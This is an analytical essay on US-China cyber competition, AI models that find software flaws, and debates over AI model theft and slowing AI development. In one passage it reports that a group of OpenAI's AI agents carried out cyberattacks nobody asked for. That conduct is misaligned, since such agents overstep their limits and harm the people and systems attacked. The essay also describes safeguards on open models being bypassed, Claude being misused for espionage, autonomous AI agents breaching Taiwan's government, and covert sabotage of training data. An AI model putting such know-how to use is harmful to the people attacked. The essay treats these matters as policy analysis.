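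Suppose each country breaks into 100 of the other's networks in a year, and 20 of the Chinese break-ins become public but only two of the American ones do. Anyone counting known cases would conclude that China is ten times as active. We don't know the real proportions, so we can't correct for this bias. It would be just as wrong to assume that successful American operations that stayed secret account for the whole gap in known cases.

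### How good Chinese defences are

Greg Austin, then a senior fellow at the IISS, made the fullest case that Chinese defences are weak, using mostly Chinese sources. China's security industry had revenue of about $6 billion in 2018, while IBM alone may have earned $4 billion from security. Chinese firms put 1.78% of their investment into security, compared with 4.78% in the United States. One Chinese company estimated that the country had about 100,000 security specialists and would need 1.4 million in 2020. China still depended on American suppliers such as Microsoft for basic protection.

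These figures describe the average Chinese organisation, but a targeted theft depends on the defences of the particular site. A country short of specialists can still assign its best ones to a few important sites. Austin concedes in The China Story's *China's cyber defence weakness* that there is no strong consensus on how to measure cyber security. He cites a United Nations agency's index that ranked China 27th in 2018, but the same index ranked Mauritius 14th, level with Japan.

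Some of Austin's other evidence is doubtful. He writes that the American company Mandiant penetrated a secret PLA hacking unit in 2013, but he says in an endnote that the company denied hacking back and that the journalist who told the story accepted he might have misunderstood. The IISS's 2021 finding of weak Chinese defences is not independent support either, since Austin worked at the institute and spoke publicly about the study.

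Robert Hannigan, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, accepted many of the IISS's conclusions but doubted that weak defences held China back much. He argued in Free Malaysia Today's *China’s cyber power at least 10 years behind the US* that China and Russia need good security less urgently than Western countries do, because criminal groups based in Russia constantly attack Western companies and nothing similar happens in reverse. This may well be true of ordinary Chinese businesses, but a Chinese AI developer would have to worry about the NSA rather than criminals.

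Ferren's view is nearly the opposite of Austin's. He argues that American hackers rarely have access to useful Chinese networks, for three reasons. The Great Firewall, which filters internet traffic crossing China's borders, blocks suspicious activity. Strict laws require network operators to have security controls, and Chinese technology is replacing foreign products that American agencies might know how to exploit.

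The disagreement may be partly due to timing, since Austin wrote in 2020 and Ferren in 2026. But Ferren gives no figures for how often American operations fail, and each of his reasons has a weakness. The IISS thought China's focus on censoring content might have distracted it from protecting its networks. A law doesn't guarantee compliance. Replacing foreign products could make security worse for a time if the Chinese ones are less mature.

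China's own account of the time centre intrusion is a further problem for Ferren's view. If it is accurate, American hackers got around the defences through employees' foreign phones and stayed active for more than two years. But China eventually detected them, and they may never have reached the timing system.

### Security at Chinese AI developers

Very little is public about how well Chinese AI developers protect themselves. In the best-known lapse, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database in January 2025 that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it soon after Wiz reported the problem.

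DeepSeek left this database open, so it had probably neglected other basic precautions. But the exposed logs were not model weights, and the company had only just become famous. It and the Chinese government have since had strong reasons to improve its security, so the lapse is weak evidence of the defences a hacker would face in late 2026. American developers make comparable mistakes. Anthropic's contractors, for example, obtained a key to its models.

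American spies often don't need to steal Chinese model weights, because DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish theirs. Unreleased models, training methods and plans would be more useful to them. The NSA has obtained some of Huawei's source code, which the company kept secret.

### Offence first, and the cuts to CISA

The Trump administration's 2026 cyber strategy, quoted by Ferren, describes American capabilities that other countries "can only begin to imagine". It proposes to defeat threats before they reach American networks and to give private companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks.

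A reasonable argument for this approach is that defenders have to protect thousands of networks, while one operation against a supplier such as QTFY can disable tools that many hackers share. Ferren himself credits Cyber Command with successes against Islamic State propaganda, Russian election interference and ransomware gangs.

He nevertheless argues that offence can't stop China. If access to Chinese networks is scarce, the United States can't carry out many operations. When an operation succeeds, Chinese hackers can switch to another contractor. Threats of retaliation are also unlikely to work, since China regards espionage and preparation for war as essential. The United States objected to the theft of intellectual property in 2015 and later to pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure, but China did not stop either.

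Trump himself has weakened such threats. When asked about Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure, he said "you don't know that", though he called them very possible. OODA Loop's *Competing with China in Cyberspace* argues that he undercut the case against Chinese spying by admitting that the United States also spies.

Ferren helped write the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, so he is not a neutral judge of its replacement. He also sets a high standard for success, because an operation can be worthwhile even if it delays Chinese hackers by only a few months. But his warning about neglected defences is convincing. CISA has lost roughly a third of its staff, and it had no Senate-confirmed director when he wrote. Cyber Command was short of trained people even before it had to support a war with Iran.

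The cuts at CISA probably affect OpenAI and Anthropic less than they affect the utilities and small suppliers that both developers rely on. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own security staff, but those companies may not know what to look for without government warnings.

### Stealing from or sabotaging a Chinese developer

The United States could probably steal from a Chinese AI developer if it made the theft a priority. It stole from Huawei, a large technology company with its own secrets to protect, and nothing public suggests that AI developers are much better guarded. This judgment relies heavily on one old case, and China has tried since 2014 to prevent another. The United States also has less to gain from theft than China does because its companies are ahead, and the most valuable thing it could steal may be accurate information about China's progress.

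Sabotage is more uncertain. There is no confirmed case of American hackers damaging anything in China, and the forecast *AI 2027* describes only a hypothetical attack. Stuxnet is the best precedent, but its makers needed about five years to prepare it, and the equipment it targeted stayed much the same during that time. An AI developer may replace its models, software and chips several times in five years, so hackers would have to work much faster or keep adapting their tools.

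American hackers might do better to imitate Stuxnet, which made its damage look like ordinary faults. If they subtly corrupted training data or software, a Chinese developer could end up with a disappointing model and no obvious reason to suspect sabotage. The hackers would need lasting access to the training computers. The developer could make this harder by isolating those computers and banning foreign phones from the building, but Stuxnet got into an Iranian plant whose computers were also isolated.

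## AI systems that find software flaws: Claude Mythos and its Chinese counterparts

AI models can now find unknown software flaws and write exploits for them, work that used to require rare human experts. A country that leads in AI might therefore also lead in hacking, even against a rival with more hackers. The best American models are only months ahead of the best Chinese ones at this work, and Chinese hackers can also use American models or free ones.

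### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had not specifically trained to hack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how the company used it to look for zero-days:

1. Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection.
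2. The model scored each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Separate copies of the model worked through the files, starting with the highest scores. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and reported either a flaw or nothing.
4. Another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

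A hacker also has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and the improvement at this step was larger. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, but it exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced working exploits 181 times.

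The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, so many of them may use the same flaw. The test also covered only the engine. A real attacker would have to get past the browser's other protections, which Mythos Preview did in a separate case by combining four flaws. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not build a working exploit for it.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in impressive results, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found the model very capable. In one of its tests, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and earned points for how much control they gained. In another, they solved hacking puzzles. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores:

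| Model | Chrome exploits | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants had found more than 10,000 flaws by September.

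Sceptics pointed out in the spring that public records credited Anthropic with finding only a few dozen flaws. That is weak evidence against the larger totals, because Anthropic withholds details until the software's makers have had time to respond, and the makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws by the announcement. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said the model had helped it find more than 270 flaws.

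### The claims of China's 360

The best-known Chinese counterpart comes from 360, one of the country's largest cybersecurity companies. Around the time of Anthropic's announcement, 360 said that its AI system had found close to 1,000 flaws, including more than 50 high-severity ones, in products such as Windows, Microsoft Office and Android. The company also credited the system with about half of the flaws 360 found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest that the company won.

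SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* summarises an analysis of these claims by Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich. 360's most striking example was a critical flaw in Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years and that its system supposedly found within minutes. But 360 also claimed to have found a flaw in the core of Windows that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so 360's claim may still be true, but Microsoft's credit is a reason to be careful with 360's other claims.

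Benincasa concluded that 360's system did not yet match the reasoning described for Mythos. He thought it was closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work instead of doing all of it alone. He told Bloomberg that even if 360 had overstated some results, AI was becoming "something closer to a scalable engine for vulnerability research".

360 raised its total to 3,432 flaws when it presented a new model, Tulongfeng, at a Beijing conference. TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* dates the event to 24 June 2026. According to the company, the Chinese government had confirmed 105 of the flaws, or about 3%. The rest may be waiting for review, or be duplicates or mistakes. A company can raise its total by searching more software or counting less serious flaws, so the rise from 1,000 to 3,432 doesn't mean that the technology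 became three times as good.

At the same event, 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, said that Chinese models still lagged by "20%-30%" in basic capability. His estimate is more believable than his company's totals because he was presenting Tulongfeng as the "Chinese Mythos" and had little reason to exaggerate its weakness. He didn't tie the figure to a test, so it can't be converted into a lag in months.

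Zhou argued that 360 could make up for a weaker model by building a better system around it. He compared the American approach to training a genius hacker, and 360's to organising a professional team. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study by the American consultancy Booz Allen, lends his argument some support. It warns that testing models on their own understates the risk, because attackers combine them with other tools. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) describes another Chinese system of this kind, in which several AI agents work together.

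### Whether China had such a system first

Shah claims in an article for CSIS that China had an AI tool for finding software flaws years before Mythos Preview, but doesn't identify the tool or cite a source.

China's AI systems for finding software flaws may have their origins in a series of Chinese contests in which programs find, fix and exploit flaws without human help. *Robot Hacking Games*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts at least seven of these contests since 2017. A team from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology won the first, and the military began running its own two years later. China has therefore worked on automated hacking for almost a decade. But the Chinese contests were prompted by a similar one that an American military research agency held in 2016, and according to CSET, no country had yet fully developed the capability.

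Another possible origin is a set of leaked documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and perhaps for training AI to help, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Rehearsing attacks is different from finding unknown flaws, and neither the contests nor the documents show that China had anything like Mythos Preview before Anthropic did.

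### How many months behind

Several organisations have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones in hacking. They mostly test open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the best of these are Chinese.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and let them attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as American models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

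In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. Barry reached this figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by comparing the newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The figure doesn't show that the gap had grown again since July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

AISI's next results suggest that both sides improved while the gap between them stayed about the same. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that a Chinese model released in October (its weights followed in November) matched one that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model could complete the hardest of AISI's simulated attacks.

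Chinese models may be further behind American ones in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a general gap of four months as of May. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated a gap of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December. Both gaps might be wider if Chinese developers did not train their models partly on the outputs of American ones.

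These figures compare models that outsiders can test, and each country's hackers may have something better. American companies keep stronger models private for a time, and in April the US government was arranging for federal agencies to use a version of Mythos. The figures also leave out 360's and Tencent's systems and anything that the MSS or the PLA has built. Public evidence doesn't show whether the real gap is longer or shorter than six or seven months. It is longer if the NSA gets American models months before their release and Chinese hackers rely on public ones, and shorter if Chinese agencies have a good private system.

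The tests also provide little evidence about attacks on a well-guarded AI developer. AISI's simulated networks in July had no defenders who could respond to an intruder and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The newer networks have stronger security, but a simulation still leaves out much of what a company's security staff can do.

### Attacks with American or free models

Hackers can use foreign models while their own country's models lag behind. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude in an espionage campaign. Booz Allen describes it as the first large campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. According to Martin, Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

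Anthropic could detect the misuse in both cases because Claude ran on computers where the company could monitor it, but a hacker who downloads an open-weight model can run it in private. According to the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, the Chinese groups that more than doubled their attacks with the help of open models used DeepSeek and other models to scout targets and develop malware. Lee recounts that TeamT5's chief analyst told Bloomberg that DeepSeek was "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". The increase in attacks doesn't necessarily mean that more of them succeeded, and the finding doesn't show that the models got the hackers into better-defended networks.

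An attack on Taiwan's government in early July 2026 came closer to showing what AI can do against real defences. Dream, an Israeli security company, called it the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies.

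The attackers' identity is uncertain. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not say who was behind it, and Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used. Booz Allen, apparently referring to the same attack, writes of suspected Chinese actors. China is the obvious suspect because it spies on Taiwan constantly, but the tool was built from two freely available frameworks that other hackers could also have used.

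Open models also make it cheap to attempt an attack many times, which suits a group like QTFY. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but a hacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had made the debate about restricting Mythos pointless. This was premature, since GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking at the time, scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview in CAISI's Chrome test. By September his argument was closer to the truth, because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with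 Z.ai and has an interest in that comparison, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

American companies' unreleased models have also found weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the American government first and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

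The discoveries could give the United States an advantage in espionage, because an agency that can break a widely used form of encryption can read messages without breaking into the computers at either end. The companies have not broken it yet, but they told the government that they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The NSA has publicly urged organisations to switch to the newer standards, which would gradually take this advantage away from its own spies.

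Any lead would be hard to keep. VandeHei reports that some American intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, and that the Trump administration asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause it. The fear is reasonable, because a mathematical method is as easy to steal as other know-how, and outside reviewers rate both companies' security no higher than level 3 on RAND's scale. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

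China might also make the discoveries itself. Two American companies made theirs separately, which suggests that a third developer with similarly strong models could do the same. If Chinese models are several months behind in this area too, China could find the weaknesses in 2027, when many organisations will still be replacing their encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish replacing their own in the first half of that year. Messages that spies have already copied would remain at risk, because new encryption protects only messages sent after the switch.

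### A lead of months and the speed of repair

A few months' lead helps defenders only if they use it to fix the flaws their better models find. Anthropic's policy is to publish the details of a flaw within 135 days (about four and a half months) of reporting it to the software's maker. If the maker takes that long to produce a fix and Chinese models are seven months behind, users have about two and a half months to install it before those models might find the same flaw. Many users take far longer than that to install fixes, including some of the telephone companies that Salt Typhoon broke into. If Chinese models are only four months behind, they could find the flaw before the fix is ready.

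Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3. Mozilla makes some Firefox fixes public before it sends the update to users. From these fixes, the model built working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A hacker with a weaker model can therefore benefit from flaws that a stronger model found, if users are slow to update.

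The two countries also handle the flaws they find differently. Anthropic reports them to the makers of the software, whose fixes protect Chinese users as well as American ones. Chinese companies must report flaws to their government, which can pass them to its hackers. Benincasa thinks this may matter more than any difference between the models, and he is probably right about Mythos and 360. A weaker system could help a country's hackers more than a stronger one if the flaws it finds go to the MSS rather than to Microsoft and Mozilla. The comparison would change if American agencies were using Mythos to collect flaws for themselves, which they would not announce.

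China's intelligence chief seems to take the American models seriously. In September Chen Yixin, who heads the MSS, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking and a risk to China's infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Better models had not yet caused a visible wave of attacks. Martin reported the same month that known flaws had reached record numbers since June but that attacks had not risen in proportion.

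For AI developers, the main danger is that such models could supply China with rare skills and unknown software flaws. A shortage of these probably limits its top-level operations more than headcount does. OpenAI and Anthropic can respond better than most targets because they can search their own systems with models that Chinese hackers won't match for months. Their suppliers may not have the same models or the staff to fix the flaws the models find, and searching code doesn't prevent employees from taking bribes.

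## Situational Awareness: the argument that China can steal the American lead

In June 2024, almost two years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that China would soon steal the most valuable American AI work unless AI companies protected it like military secrets. He was mainly concerned with systems that did not yet exist: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be able to do the work of human experts, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. He expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence by automating AI research.

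His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence will decide which country is militarily dominant.
2. A thief can copy both the weights of a finished model and the methods for building one.
3. China's intelligence services are able to steal them and will come to treat this as a top priority.
4. American AI companies guard their work about as well as ordinary start-ups do.
5. The American lead is therefore worth little until those companies improve their security.

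### Military power and the value of methods

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner supports the first premise with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 troops, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expects superintelligence to fit decades of weapons research into a few years, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks a few months might be enough if AI were improving very fast.

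The coalition had already built its better weapons, however, while a country with a better model would still have to design, manufacture and deploy its weapons. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) raises this objection to a later version of the argument, pointing out that drones also require minerals, energy, factories and trained military units. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would rapidly build more factories, but that is another prediction. If AI turns out to be very important but not decisive, theft would still do damage, but extreme measures to prevent it would be harder to justify.

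Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputed Aschenbrenner's forecast that AGI could arrive by 2027. Most of his technical objections look weaker now. For example, he wrote that language models could not reason, but less than two years later Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. His political warning is still relevant. Leaders who expect a struggle for survival to be settled within a few years could justify almost anything to win it, whereas a decade would leave time for safety research and building trust with China.

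On the second premise, Aschenbrenner was at first more worried about methods than weights. He conceded that GPT-4's weights would not help China much without the methods used to train them. But he thought American companies were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI, which could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger.

"Situational Awareness" assumes that better methods make computing about 3.2 times as productive each year, which is close to the 2.8 times that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give. At 3.2 times a year, two years of progress is worth about ten times as much computing. A two-year lead in methods would be worth that much only if the rival made no progress of its own during those two years.

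### The evidence about China

Aschenbrenner's main evidence of what intelligence services can do is a long list of hacks. Two, the theft of 22 million American security clearance files and the changes to Google's source code, probably refer to break-ins that Americans have blamed on China. But another, the infiltration of an isolated nuclear weapons programme, appears to mean Stuxnet, which was probably American and Israeli. Criminals were probably behind another, the theft of 110 million customers' financial details. Aschenbrenner says that the list covers states in general and "less advanced actors". The list shows that skilled hackers can get into well-guarded places, but it is much weaker evidence about China in particular.

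He also quotes Wray's uncheckable claim that China's hacking programme is bigger than every other major nation's combined.

His most relevant example is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI technology to take to China. Ding pasted text from Google's source files into Apple's Notes app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding was an insider who did not have to break into anything, so the case provides little evidence about Chinese hackers. It better supports the fourth premise, because Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any AI developer.

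The claim about China's priorities was a forecast. Aschenbrenner thought Chinese leaders had not yet grasped how important AGI would be, and that they would spend billions of dollars on stealing it once they did. There are signs of growing interest. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies and found that they were especially interested in AI. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and the figure does not show how many attacks succeeded or whether Beijing now ranks AI first.

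### Which premise carries the weight

In 2024, the argument depended mainly on its fourth premise, that security was weak. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that researchers gossiped about their work at parties in San Francisco. Google DeepMind had rated its own security at the lowest level of its scale. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. Much of the other evidence is anecdotal, though Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and was in a good position to know.

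Situational Awareness claimed that AI companies could barely keep out amateurs. If so, it hardly mattered how good China's hackers were. Outside reviewers now put OpenAI and Anthropic at about level 3 on RAND's security scale, well above what it described, so the argument depends more than it did on the third premise, about China's ability and priorities.

Aschenbrenner's evidence that China could defeat strong private security is especially thin. He cites one unnamed expert, who thought that if China made stealing AGI weights its top priority, it could probably do so even after a private crash programme on security. The expert thought that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft below 10%. Aschenbrenner needs this estimate to argue for a government project, but not to argue for better company security.

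Such a project would put models in isolated data centres guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. Critics say this would slow American research. Aschenbrenner replies that working at 90% of full speed and keeping the lead is better than working at full speed and losing everything to theft. The reply is persuasive if the slowdown is 10% and the alternative is a total loss. But a company might lose only some of its secrets, and strict security could also delay safety research, because safety researchers need access to the most capable models.

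*Situational Awareness* gives two examples to show that secrecy can work. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite, a material useful for nuclear reactors. German scientists mismeasured it and chose a worse material. Trading firms also keep methods secret that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. But trading firms don't usually face a large state's intelligence service. And Soviet spies obtained the design of the atomic bomb from inside the American project despite its strict secrecy.

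### The record of known thefts

Critics object that no state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading American model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed case, and none appears to have become public since. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese AI companies and accused them of distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which does not require access to the weights.

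The usual reply to the lack of reported thefts is that a skilled theft stays hidden. Volt Typhoon was inside some American networks for about four years before Microsoft disclosed the campaign, and a company that discovered a theft might prefer not to announce it. The lack of reports is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would be likely to become public.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that China has already stolen a leading model's weights. If such a theft would have had a 20% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of a known case should lower the estimate only to about 44% (0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5)). If the chance of discovery was 70%, the estimate should fall to about 23%. The lack of a known case is therefore evidence against a theft, though possibly weak evidence. The possibility of a hidden theft is not a reason to raise the estimate above 50%.

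The record is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's actual prediction, which was that methods would leak first, within 12 to 24 months. Methods can leak through a conversation or a bribe, which leaves less trace than the transfer of a file of several terabytes. By June 2026 the 24 months had passed, and outsiders could not tell whether he had been right.

He also expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. But Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American models in December 2026. Leaked methods could explain the small gap, but so could Chinese developers' own research, published papers and distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is correct, China has been able to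 narrow the gap without stealing model weights.

### Whether a thief could use what it stole

Scholars of military technology have long doubted that theft is enough to catch up. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that China struggled to turn the data its hackers collected into a competitive advantage. Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that modern weapons are too complex to copy from stolen plans. Engineers learn much of what they need from experience and never write it down. China, for example, had trouble matching the American F-22 fighter despite its spying.

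Stolen model weights are a finished product that can run unchanged on suitable chips, whereas a stolen drawing of a jet engine is of little use to a factory that can't make the blades. Running the weights also requires software and engineers who understand large models, but Chinese companies already have both.

The objection is more serious for stolen methods. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner replies by separating the skill of running a huge training process from the recipe for the model. He accepts that the skill takes experience, but thinks Chinese developers have it. He says an insider could explain the recipe in an hour-long call.

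Aschenbrenner is probably right that skilled Chinese engineers could use stolen methods for building AI models. But the more skilled they are, the more likely they are to discover good methods themselves, and then secrecy protects less of the American lead. In 2024 he could answer that China had produced none of the recent breakthroughs. That answer is weaker now because DeepSeek has introduced efficient model designs of its own.

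Computing power is a bigger obstacle for China than skill. Aschenbrenner's worst fear is that China steals a model that can automate AI research and uses it to overtake the United States. How much China could do with the model would depend on how many copies it could run. If American companies had enough chips for a million automated researchers and China had a tenth as many chips, China could run only 100,000, and they would have less computing power for their experiments.

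Aschenbrenner doubted that chips would hold China back for long. He estimated that Huawei's chips gave two to three times less performance for the money than Nvidia's, and noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. In Senate testimony, by contrast, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic benefits when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but the point is sound, because a stolen model is worth less to China the larger the American advantage in chips.

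### Opposite policies from the same premise

Someone who believes that the American lead will leak could support at least three policies.

The first is to secure the companies and keep racing. This is Aschenbrenner's view. He hopes for a lead of about two years, so that the United States could spend perhaps six months of it on safety at a critical moment. He thinks neither country would dare to slow down if the lead were only two months. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, published in May 2026, also favours extending the lead, and recommends tighter chip controls and action against distillation to avoid a close race.

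A large lead could also provoke an attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that China might attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed AGI was near. Aschenbrenner acknowledged a similar incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before it was too late.

The second policy is to slow down, because China benefits from whatever American companies build. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports the argument that if China's progress depends on America's, regulating American companies would slow both countries. President Trump takes the opposite view, that slowing down would give China an edge. The newsletter essay *America First* claims that no other country can produce a leading model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down alone.

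The House committee's finding about extracted capabilities supports this reasoning, but the committee's first recommendation is to build an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. Committee members and advocates of a slowdown could agree on how China is catching up but disagree about how to respond.

The third policy is to negotiate while the United States still has a lead to bargain with. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on both governments to discuss a slower pace at their September talks. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. That threat would be less effective if China could steal what it needed.

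Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He thought either country could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking one, and he would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter was about the speed of AI progress, not theft. But *America First* points out that the case for international coordination assumes that China might otherwise overtake the United States.

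Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed that AI companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

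China's ability to catch up limits the AI slowdown that Dario Amodei proposed. He wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). To protect that lead, he wanted a crackdown on unauthorised distillation and stronger security at AI companies. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

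The limit leaves little room for the lead of a year or two that Aschenbrenner hoped for. In June, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). Raschka's later figure for public models is even lower.

The more China's progress depends on copying American models, the less a slowdown would shrink the American lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and works at half speed for a year. If China keeps up its own pace, the whole lead disappears. If half of China's progress comes from copying, and that half slows with the American models, China gains only three months. If all of it comes from copying, the lead stays at six months. Amodei warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. That is most likely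 if China can make progress without American models, but his call for a crackdown on distillation implies that China partly depends on them.

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and still wants both talks with China and controls on chip exports. He also proposes legislation that might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Chinese developers did not wait too, a single 90-day delay could use up nearly all of a three-month lead.

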